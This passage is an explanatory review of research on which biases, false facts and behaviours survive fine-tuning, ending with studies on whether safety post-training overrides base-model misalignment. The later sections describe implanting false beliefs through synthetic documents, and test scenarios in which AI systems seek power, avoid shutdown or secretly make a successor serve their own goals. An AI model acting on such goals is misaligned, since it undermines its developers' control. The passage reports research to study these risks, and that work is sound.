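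The models fell into two groups, one relying on shared words and the other on sentence structure. Models within each group were connected to one another, but there were barriers between the groups. These barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary examples, where both strategies perform similarly. A model's group predicted its score on the misleading pairs much better than its sharpness (how steeply the loss rises when the weights move slightly) did. In a second task, recognising duplicate questions, the models again split into groups with different strategies.

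More training did not reliably move a model into the better group. On the duplicate questions, models near the boundary between basins sometimes drifted into the other one, but models well inside either basin settled further into it. The parent's weights thus made a few strategies available, and chance during fine-tuning determined which one each model used. A developer who finds a shortcut in one fine-tuned model might do better to repeat fine-tuning with a different random order than to continue the same run.

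Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, tested the influence of the starting weights more directly. Chijiwa took the sequence of weight changes from one training run, rearranged it to match a second network's hidden units, and added it to that network's starting weights. When the first run had started from weights that generalised poorly and the second network's starting weights generalised better, the resulting network also generalised better. Since the weight changes came from the weaker run, the improvement must have come from the new starting weights.

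### Planted cues and different mechanisms

Two models in the same loss basin could still reach their answers in different ways. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) examined how far the geometry of the loss landscape reveals such differences. They first had to define what it means for two models to work in the same way.

Suppose a dataset allows one property of an image, such as its background, to change while everything else stays fixed. Lubana and colleagues call a model invariant to that change if randomising the property does not raise its loss:

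loss on the original data = average loss after randomising the property

Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes in the input. A model that recognises cows by their shape and one that recognises them by the grass behind them may be equally accurate, but only the first is invariant to the background. The definition covers only the properties that the researcher thinks to vary.

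To control those properties, Lubana and colleagues added cues to standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small pictures, they added a three-by-three-pixel box whose position indicated the category. Networks learn such an easy cue in preference to the picture itself. The researchers could then test a network with the box absent, in the right place or in a random place, or with the box kept and the picture swapped for one from another category.

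Networks trained with and without the cue had loss barriers on the straight line between them, and reordering the hidden units did not remove these barriers. Lubana and colleagues did find curved paths of low loss between the networks. From this and similar results, they conjecture that two models must use different mechanisms if a barrier remains between them after any such reordering. They proved this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Two models without a barrier may still use different mechanisms.

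The conjecture suggests why clean data may fail to remove a cue. Fine-tuning usually ends in the parent's basin, and networks in that basin generally used the parent's mechanism in the experiments. When Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images without the box cue, those trained at small or medium learning rates mostly stayed connected to their parents and still relied on the box when it was added back. A large learning rate could break the connection, though it may also damage useful features. The dependence on the cue also changed when every image in the original training had carried one, because the network had learned nothing about the pictures themselves and had to develop a new mechanism to fit the clean images.

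Lubana and colleagues then designed connectivity-based fine-tuning to push a network out of the old basin deliberately. Its loss has three parts:

- the ordinary loss on clean images;
- a barrier term, which picks a random point on the line between the new and old weights and pushes the loss there, on images with the cue, towards 1;
- an invariance term, which pulls together the network's average internal responses to each category with and without the cue.

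The method needed both the barrier term, which makes the network stop using its old mechanism, and the invariance term, which steers it towards one that does not use the cue.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the box in 60% of the images and then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the category the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

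| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Picture swapped, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all layers | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer first, then all | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

Ordinary fine-tuning scored highest on clean images, but the network's predictions still followed the box in 83.4% of cases where the picture contradicted it. Connectivity-based fine-tuning scored 1.6 points lower on clean images and almost completely removed the dependence on the box.

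Connectivity-based fine-tuning worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories and where the cues were boxes with both a colour and a position. When 90% of the original images contained cues, the network's predictions still followed the box 46.0% of the time after connectivity-based fine-tuning, compared with 57.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning also had more information than the other methods in the comparison, because it used images with the cue as well as clean ones. The other methods used only clean images, and as in the linear example, nothing in the clean data penalised the old dependence. To use connectivity-based fine-tuning, a developer needs to know what the cue is and have examples of it. A developer who knows the cue could also add images in which it is misleading and fine-tune in the ordinary way, but these results don't cover that option.

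### Evidence from language models

Researchers have begun to look for the same pattern in large language models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) took Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights and moved those weights in random directions. The models' scores on standard tests stayed nearly constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. For one Qwen model and one test, the researchers established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions left the score unchanged at a given distance. The regions where scores held steady were larger in bigger models.

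Chen and colleagues measured their basins by counting correct answers, so these are not quite the same as the basins in the image experiments. The underlying probabilities changed smoothly, and a model often reached the same conclusion in different words. Fine-tuning also does not move in a random direction, though when Qwen's developers fine-tuned it on data similar to its earlier training, the path looked much like a random one. Fine-tuning on less similar instructions followed a narrower path, on which scores fell sooner. Moving in the worst possible direction destroyed the model's abilities almost at once. Large models can therefore change without losing what they have learned, but only if the new data do not push them in a harmful direction.

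A model may keep an old ability even when fine-tuning changes its behaviour. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities of the small models it studied. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that changed how the models used those capabilities. A capability that seemed lost came back within a few steps of further fine-tuning on a related task. An inherited error that disappears from a model's answers might return in the same way.

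The type of training also affects how much of the old behaviour remains. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of tools. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and measured how far each moved the model's answers from the original ones by the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(y) × log(p₀(y) / p(y))

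Here p₀(y) is the probability the original model gives to an answer y, p(y) is the probability the new model gives to it, and the sum runs over all answers. The KL divergence is zero if the two models always give the same probabilities.

At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning kept the model's answers closer to its original ones than supervised fine-tuning did. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to copy answers from elsewhere, which may be very different. The result is similar to how gradient descent in linear models finds the solution nearest the starting weights, except that here the distance is between outputs.

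Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed the explanation with a small image network that had to answer an even number with any even digit and an odd number with any odd digit. Supervised training on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the network's existing answers preserved its old skills even better than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning might also preserve more of a model's old errors, at least where the reward does not penalise them, but the study measured general skills and did not track particular mistakes.

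*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports the most direct test of what pre-training leaves behind. Yang and Park trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The data did not include the cities' coordinates, so the models had to learn a kind of map from these statements. All 278 used the same data and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples.

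Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. Each training question used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups. The models' final pre-training losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Repeating the fine-tuning in a different random order made much less difference, except for models near the middle of the range.

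The models whose weights changed least during fine-tuning tended to do best on the mixed questions. Those with poor internal maps changed more because they had to distort the maps to fit the new task. A small change in weights can therefore mean that the parent model had already learned what the new task needs, and is not in itself a sign of a fault.

In a further experiment, no pre-training statement connected a city in the Americas with one elsewhere, and the models formed two separate maps. Yang and Park fine-tuned the models on the missing connections before teaching them the angle task. Accuracy on the mixed questions was still only 11%, and none of 25 runs did better than the models with poor maps. Adding the missing input was enough to remove the inherited error in the linear example, but here the missing connections came too late to join the maps, at least with the amount of training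 Yang and Park used.

Training a model's internal activity to match that of a better model did work. It raised two of the poor models from the bottom of the range to 28% and 27%, whereas training one to imitate the better model's outputs left it at about 7%. Matching internal activity also helped the models with two separate maps. Yang and Park repeated the experiment on Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary text, using versions that differed only in their random seeds. For a model with 160 million weights, accuracy on unfamiliar questions that combine two facts rose to 40.3%, compared with 25.6% for a control model trained to match its own earlier activity. Only matching the deeper layers produced the gain.

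## Which biases and false beliefs survive fine-tuning

Gradient descent is unlikely to remove an inherited error when nothing in the new training data contradicts it. Researchers have tested how far this holds for several kinds of error, from classifying an image as a dog because it contains a coloured square to producing false statements about the world. The simplest tests use images, because it is easy to introduce an error through them and measure whether it survives fine-tuning.

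### A yellow square in dog photographs

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, left the labels unchanged, and trained a network on the result. They then fine-tuned the network on other image collections, none of which contained the square. To measure what remained of the planted error, they took the images that the fine-tuned network classified correctly and added the square to them:

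success rate = P(wrong answer with the square | right answer without it)

A square can also cause errors by covering part of the picture, so the researchers compared the result with that of a network trained on ImageNet photographs without squares.

The planted error survived on every kind of target data tested when only the last layer was retrained. It also survived, though more weakly, when all layers were retrained. Most of this work used one small network, ResNet-18. In repeat tests on CIFAR-10, other architectures resisted the square better than ResNet-18 did when all layers were retrained.

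Adding the square to more of the original dog photographs made the source network more sensitive to it but had no consistent effect on the fine-tuned network. The strength of an error in the source network may therefore be a poor predictor of its strength after fine-tuning.

Salman and colleagues then tried to correct the error by adding squares at random to target images of every category, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This removed the model's dependence on the square when all layers could change, but not when only the last layer could. The last layer can only reweight the features it receives from the frozen layers. If those features mix the square with real signs of a dog, the last layer cannot discard the square and keep the signs of a dog.

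### Biases that nobody planted

Salman and colleagues ran similar tests with more natural biases. The table shows what they found under each method of fine-tuning.

| Inherited association | Fine-tuning data | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square with dogs | No squares | Survived | Survived, more weakly |
| Yellow square with dogs | Squares at random | Partly survived | Removed |
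| People with dogs | Cats and dogs, no people | Survived | Survived |
| Men with old age, women with youth | Equal numbers of old and young faces for each gender shown | Survived | Survived |
| Yellow disc with tennis balls | Collections with no tennis-ball category | Survived | Survived |

For the test with people, the source network learned to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which people appeared only with dogs. Fine-tuning used 485 photographs of each animal, none of which included people. Including people in the fine-tuning photographs might have corrected the error, but a developer who wanted a pet classifier would have no obvious reason to include them.

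The test with faces is harder to explain. The source network learned to tell old faces from young ones using 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, while a comparison network trained on 2,500 of each. Both networks then trained on new faces. The one from the skewed data remained more sensitive to gender, even when all layers could change and the new data contradicted the association between age and gender by including 2,500 faces from each group. Perhaps the association survived because the task had not changed, so the network already classified most of the new examples correctly and the remaining errors changed its weights only slightly.

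A network trained on the unaltered ImageNet dataset tends to classify a picture as "tennis ball" when it contains a yellow disc. After the network was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has no such category, adding the disc still skewed its predictions towards one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. A chain-link pattern had a similar effect. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were largely unaffected, so the sensitivity did not come from the CIFAR-10 data alone. An ImageNet network trained without tennis balls would have been a stricter comparison.

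### Correcting the bias with new data

Wang and Russakovsky measured how much the fine-tuning data must change to correct a bias. They allowed all layers to change throughout.

In one study, researchers first trained one network to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and three comparison networks to recognise other attributes, such as hats. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 portraits to recognise a new attribute. They measured bias by the false-positive gap, which is the rate at which a network wrongly reported the attribute in women minus the rate for men. For seven of eleven attributes, the network trained on gender was no more biased than the most biased comparison network. It was more biased for the other four, including blond hair and bags under the eyes. The inherited difference for bags under the eyes disappeared when fine-tuning used about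 4,096 portraits.

Networks were more likely to inherit the bias when gender was easier to detect than the attribute itself, and when the fine-tuning data also linked the two. Under those conditions, no longer using gender to predict the attribute would do little to reduce a network's training error.

Wang and Russakovsky next tried changing the link in the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. They raised this share, either by using different portraits or by giving more weight to some of the existing ones, but did not change the test data. The table gives the results for MoCo, a network pre-trained without labels. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

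| Women's share of positive examples | AUC, different portraits | Gap, different portraits | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Moving from 20% to 40% removed most of the gap but lowered the AUC by about 0.03. Reweighting required no new portraits but corrected less. With only 128 portraits, larger changes were necessary. In a chair-recognition test with 5,000 photographs, moving from 20% to 40% reduced the gap from −0.024 to −0.002 without lowering the AUC of 0.84.

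A few examples could also compensate for gaps in the parent's training data. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned two networks to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection. When only 10% of the 128 training images came from Dollar Street, the network pre-trained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, and the one pre-trained on a more diverse collection scored 13.1%. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, about thirteen more photographs, took the ImageNet network to 21.7%. The other network might also have improved with those photographs, so this doesn't show that the choice of parent stopped mattering.

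Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. That explanation fits the yellow square results but not the face results, where the association survived with all layers trainable. The two groups also measured different things. Salman and colleagues isolated the inherited part of the bias by comparing networks fine-tuned identically from a biased and an unbiased parent. Wang and Russakovsky's corrections reduced the total bias, some of which came from the skewed fine-tuning data. A network with little total bias can still be more biased than it would have been with a different parent.

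These corrections, like connectivity-based fine-tuning, require a developer to know about the bias. Someone fine-tuning a network to recognise aircraft could easily balance the data by airline or weather, but would be unlikely to think of balancing it for tennis balls.

### Differences between pre-trained image models

How a parent model was trained may affect how much of its bias survives fine-tuning. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, compared six pre-trained networks. For pairs of image sets, such as cars alone and cars with men, they measured how similar each network's internal responses to the two sets were. They then ranked the pairs by similarity before and after fine-tuning and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means fine-tuning left the order unchanged.

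Three of the networks were ResNet-50s pre-trained on the same ImageNet photographs. After fine-tuning on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the one pre-trained with labels scored 0.87. Of the two pre-trained without labels, MoCo scored 0.37 and SimCLR scored 0.82. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that networks pre-trained with labels on large datasets are more likely to keep their biases, but the SimCLR result means that pre-training without labels does not always prevent this.

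Their score is also a limited measure of inherited bias because it compares rankings and can miss changes in an association's strength. BiT, a network pre-trained on about 20 million labelled images, associated men with cars and women with fashion about twice as strongly after fine-tuning on the larger Open Images collection. In CLIP, pre-trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, the same association weakened by about a fifth. The models may also have relearned some of the associations from the new photographs, and there was no otherwise similar parent model without those associations for comparison.

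### Cognitive biases in language models

Language models show some human cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a later estimate. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether such biases come mainly from the base model or from the instruction data used in fine-tuning.

The researchers measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. To test anchoring, for example, they asked the model what share of a resource to allocate, either directly or after asking whether the share should exceed 74%. They converted the difference between the average answers into a score from −1 to 1, where positive numbers indicate the expected bias. For 30 of the biases, they used 1,000 test cases each.

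Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google, separately on each of two instruction datasets, a procedure they call cross-tuning. Tulu-2 contains conversations and had previously been used to fine-tune OLMo, while Flan covers over a thousand language tasks and had been used to fine-tune T5. Training each combination with three random seeds gave twelve models.

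The scores for a given bias varied somewhat between seeds, slightly more than scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Averaging over the seeds gave a more stable picture. The researchers then treated each model's scores as a point in space and checked whether the points grouped better by base model or by instruction data. One measure they used is the silhouette score, which for each point is

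(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other points in its own group and b is the average distance to points in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means compact, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

| How the models are grouped | One score per bias | Separate scores for each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
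| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By a clustering algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 |

Grouping the models by base model worked much better than grouping them by instruction data, and about as well as letting an algorithm find the groups. But its score was still low, at 0.104. Models with different bases were only about 12% further apart, on average, than models with the same base, so the base model leaves a lot of the variation unexplained.

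Two biases that Itzhak and colleagues studied closely make it less clear what the models inherited. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is the tendency to judge whether a conclusion follows logically by how plausible it is. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.17 on the certainty effect and 0.50 on belief bias, while OLMo scored −0.13 and −0.32. Most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction associated with their base, positive for T5 and negative for OLMo. But before any fine-tuning, both models had scored close to zero, with 0.09 and −0.03 for T5 and 0.00 and 0.04 for OLMo.

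Testing the base T5 model would have missed the belief bias, which became visible only after fine-tuning. The model seems to have inherited what Itzhak and colleagues call a latent bias, a tendency to develop the bias during fine-tuning.

The experiment used LoRA, which limits how far fine-tuning can change a model and so could exaggerate the base model's influence. The researchers reduced this risk by using high ranks, between 64 and 512, and requiring the LoRA models to achieve at least 85% of the MMLU gain from full fine-tuning. But MMLU tests knowledge rather than bias, and the LoRA models' average bias scores correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the fully fine-tuned originals. The researchers also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

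Itzhak and colleagues also checked the result without LoRA, using six fully fine-tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had trained on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. These also grouped by base model, so LoRA is less likely to have produced the main result. However, six models is a small sample, and the researchers did not control their training.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pre-training data, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the difference in results. A cleaner test would pre-train one architecture on two bodies of text and fine-tune both versions identically, but Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive.

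Steed and colleagues' *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) tested bias transfer in language models, and its results suggest that fine-tuning data plays a larger role. Wang and Russakovsky cite such work for the finding that the fine-tuning dataset affects bias more than the pre-training dataset does. However, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had reported that reducing a model's bias before its final fine-tuning could still help afterwards. It covered four tasks, including detecting hate speech and predicting people's occupations from short biographies.

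Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the kind of bias studied. A classifier that learns to predict occupations from labelled biographies is trained on data that directly show how gender and occupation are related in those biographies. Most conversations in an instruction dataset have nothing to do with anchoring or the certainty effect, so training on them would do little to change such biases inherited from the base model.

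### Replacing a false fact

A false fact should be easier to correct than a vague tendency, because a developer can write down the right answer and train on it. Experiments that implant false facts show that fine-tuning can change what a model treats as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes 25 models, each trained on 10,000 synthetic documents written as if one false fact were true. These models held to the fact under challenge better than models trained to accept facts from their prompts. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model changed its beliefs after training on synthetic documents, even though the original model rated many of them as highly artificial. The same method could presumably replace a false fact with a true one, though 10,000 documents is a lot for one correction.

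Training on the new answer doesn't necessarily suppress the old one. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, track the margin between them:

margin = log p(new answer) − log p(old answer)

When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion weights in the ordinary way, it learned the new answers but still gave the old ones a high probability. If the new answer has a probability of 0.5 and the old one 0.4, the model favours the new answer, but a small later change in the weights could reverse this. The margin between the two answers, measured as the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities, is 0.22. If the old answer's probability falls to 0.01, the margin rises to 3.9.

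One remedy adds a penalty for preferring the old answer and looks for weights with low sharpness, so that later changes do less damage. It improved performance on varied forms of the questions by an average of 12.42 percentage points over ordinary LoRA training. It requires the developer to know both the outdated answer and the correct one.

Fine-tuning may correct a fact but leave related facts unchanged. A model that learns that a company has moved from Paris to Rome may still place its headquarters in France. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that edit a model's weights carried fewer than half of the changes through to associated facts on RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits. Supplying the new fact in the prompt worked better.

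The form of the training examples makes a large difference to whether a model can use a fact or only repeat it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models saw the same statement repeatedly, while others saw 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. With repetition, the share of answers that at least contained the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that used it correctly, compared with 3 to 4 points for varied examples. A model trained by repetition might recite the melting point but fail to conclude that a Zorvathine container would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen.

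### Damage to other facts

Correcting one fact can also make a model wrong about others. In an early study of this risk, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on separate questions.

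The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned few of the unknown facts, they did little harm. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and had become worse at recalling what it knew before. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship as

test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a fraction of the whole training set, and accuracy is a percentage. The damage was clearest when all the training facts were unknown. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% with early stopping but 55.8% after 50 passes.

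A correction to a firmly held false belief is usually an unknown fact in this sense, because the model never gives the right answer. Stopping fine-tuning early would protect the model's other knowledge but might leave the false belief uncorrected.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports similar damage from fine-tuning a model to match biological terms with their database identifiers. Of 43 pairs that the model could already match correctly, it got 24 wrong at some point during training. This happened much less often to pairs included in the training data, which suggests that developers should include the facts they want the model to retain.

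Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, studied how errors spread through a network of 432,562 facts, in which two facts are neighbours if they share a person, place or other entity. They used LoRA to teach a model a false fact in place of a true one, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. The training data also included 500 other questions, mostly meant to protect unrelated knowledge. They then retested the model on questions it had previously answered correctly, about facts up to five steps from the changed one. Across four models, about 36% of these answers became wrong.

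Models were more likely to start getting a fact wrong if its answer was popular, meaning an entity to which many other facts point, even though they had probably seen such facts often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that popular facts share internal pathways with many others, so training on one fact disturbs them more easily. They also found that updating popular facts changed the models' attention more.

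The damage varied too much for any single rate to be a reliable guide. In one test with Qwen3.5-9B, 79.8% of the connected facts became wrong. Penalising changes to the model's answers on a small set of popular facts reduced this to 68.0%, while using randomly chosen facts instead reduced it to 74.7%. In another test, Zhang and colleagues made 100 updates at once and then asked about facts that shared no entities with the updates. Qwen3.5-9B lost 89.9% of its correct answers on one benchmark, while Gemma-4-31B lost 9.3% on another. Qwen's high loss on unconnected facts looks more like general damage from the training than errors spreading from one fact to the next.

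### Facts that disappear and return

A model can stop giving a fact in its answers even though the fact is still stored in its weights. Researchers have studied this with invented biographies, which let them control exactly what a model knows. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that when a model began to learn about new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Replaying some of the old biographies during training partly prevented this.

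*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that recall can return even without replay. In some runs, a model lost a set of old facts, recovered many of them while still training only on new ones, and then slowly lost them again.

They explain this with a small model in which the internal representations of all facts have a component in common, with strength α. Training on new facts then moves the representation h of every old fact in nearly the same way:

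rate of change of h ≈ −α × average error gradient on the new facts

If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, this common shift favours that part and makes old facts with answers elsewhere inaccessible, though the old facts keep their positions relative to one another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with recalling them too, and further training reverses it. The slow loss at the end comes from changes to individual facts, which build up and do not reverse. If the new answers come from the whole vocabulary, the common shift largely cancels out and only the slow loss occurs.

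When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift in a model trained on the biographies, the collapse did not occur, which confirmed that the shift was the cause. In a pre-trained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. The mechanism does not depend on whether a fact is true, so inherited falsehoods could return too.

O'Neill and colleagues found traces of forgotten facts after teaching a model twenty invented facts in sequence. When they taught each fact by repetition, the model ended up correctly answering only 1% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% when they used varied examples. How much the model forgot depended on how they taught the later facts, while the method used for the earlier fact made no clear difference. Repetition also changed the weights more, which may account for some of the extra forgetting.

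In 54 cases, a model trained by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact. Most of its wrong answers stated the newest fact. Yet training had raised the log-probability the model gave to a statement of the earlier fact, and typically 69% of that rise remained. This suggests that the model kept some information about the earlier fact but could no longer use it to answer questions, though O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the answers.

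Researchers have also recovered facts that had been replaced by directly editing a model's weights. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Holmov and colleagues of ROME and MEMIT, two methods that replace a fact by changing selected weights. Masking fewer than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of the edits, including edits the researchers had not used to choose the mask. Most of the replaced facts must therefore have survived elsewhere in the model.

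## Whether safety training overrides what a base model learned

A fact that has disappeared from a model's answers can still be in its weights, and the same may be true of harmful behaviour. Most people use a base model only after post-training, part of which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and to act as its developers intend. A fault in the base model would hardly matter if this safety training replaced everything the model had learned about how to behave. But if the training only hides the fault, or misses it, the fault reaches every model post-trained from that base, including other companies' models, such as those Cursor builds on Moonshot's weights.

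Researchers call a model aligned if it acts as its developers intend, and misaligned if it does not.

### Adding text about AI to pre-training

Base models learn from web text that includes many stories and articles about AI systems deceiving people or seizing power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text makes models misaligned and whether post-training removes the effect. It compared base models that differed mainly in their pre-training data, a kind of comparison that Itzhak and colleagues had considered too expensive. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and cost about $35,000 to train from start to finish.

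The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, in four versions:

- the ordinary data, unfiltered;
- the same data without most documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the web text and which other documents replaced;
- the ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems choose harmful actions;
- the ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems face similar situations and choose well.

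To measure misalignment, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions with the help of a language model. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, avoid being shut down or pursue some other aim of its own. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it serve the developers' goals or secretly serve the model's own. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action, so random guessing would give 50%.

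All the models then went through the same two stages of post-training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations. The second, direct preference optimisation, used about 270,000 pairs of answers and made the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Both stages included safety examples. Tice and colleagues tested the finished models with and without an instruction to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

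They also trained versions with the synthetic documents added only late, either during mid-training or in a further billion tokens of training after it. The table gives misalignment rates (%) on the 2,671 questions about situations that the synthetic documents covered.

| Text about AI in the base model's training | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
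| Ordinary amount | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned AI added in mid-training | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned AI added after mid-training | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned AI added in mid-training | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned AI added after mid-training | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

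With the instruction, the model whose training data included text about aligned AI throughout chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The gap was almost as large on the other 1,503 questions, for which the researchers had written no documents (7% compared with 31%). Both models had the same post-training, so the difference must have come from the base models.

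Post-training brought the models closer together, partly by making the best ones worse. The base models' rates ranged from 0.9% to 73.5%, and the finished models' rates ranged from 13.2% to 45.7% without the instruction. Tice and colleagues attribute the worsening to a mismatch between the safety examples, which dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests from users, and the questions, which were about deception and the pursuit of power.

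The model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pre-training finished with a misalignment rate of 21%, lower than the unfiltered model's 34% and lower than that of the model trained on almost no text about AI. If pre-training simply locked in whatever it taught, the first model should have finished worse than the unfiltered one. Yet the same kind of text did lasting harm when it came late. Models that received it in mid-training or afterwards finished at about 42%, although they had seen only about 500 million tokens of it, compared with 5.5 billion for the first model.

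Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to bad behaviour early in training may learn to represent it more distinctly, which would give post-training a clearer target. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the misalignment rate of the model trained on misaligned text throughout had already dropped sharply at the start of mid-training, when the share of such text had not changed. They have no explanation for this drop. They could also train each version only once, so their error estimates cover differences in how the questions were worded but not random variation between training runs.

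The two-option test is also a crude measure of how a model would act, and the synthetic documents closely matched most of its questions. Long fictional stories with admirable AI characters helped much less. On a separate personality test, post-training removed most of the differences between the models.

A model can also reach a low rate without added aligned text. OLMo-2, a model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, did so, scoring 7.7% with the same instruction. Its pre-training and post-training both differed from those in the experiment, so it is unclear which of them lowered the rate.

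### Elasticity

The idea that models hold on to their pre-training is older. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argued that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return an aligned model to its pre-trained behaviour, much as a stretched spring returns to its original length. They expressed this in a formula modelled on the physics of springs:

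F ∝ |D| × ΔKL

Here |D| is the size of a training dataset, and ΔKL is how much further a disturbance, such as a little extra fine-tuning, moves the model's outputs from that dataset. F is the same for every dataset, so the model loses more of the influence of smaller datasets. Tice and colleagues trained their models on about 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning. By this formula, a disturbance would damage the fit to the fine-tuning data about 140 times as much as the fit to the earlier data.

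The derivation treats a model as if it had learned all its datasets together, so the order of training makes no difference. But in experiments by Tice and colleagues, 500 million tokens at the end of training changed a base model more than 5.5 billion spread throughout it. A theory based only on dataset size cannot explain that result.

Ji and colleagues also tested elasticity directly. They fine-tuned Llama models on three equal parts of a dataset in turn, saving a checkpoint after each. They then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate the answers of later ones (forward training), and later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones (inverse training). Inverse training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which they took as evidence that undoing alignment is easier than adding it.

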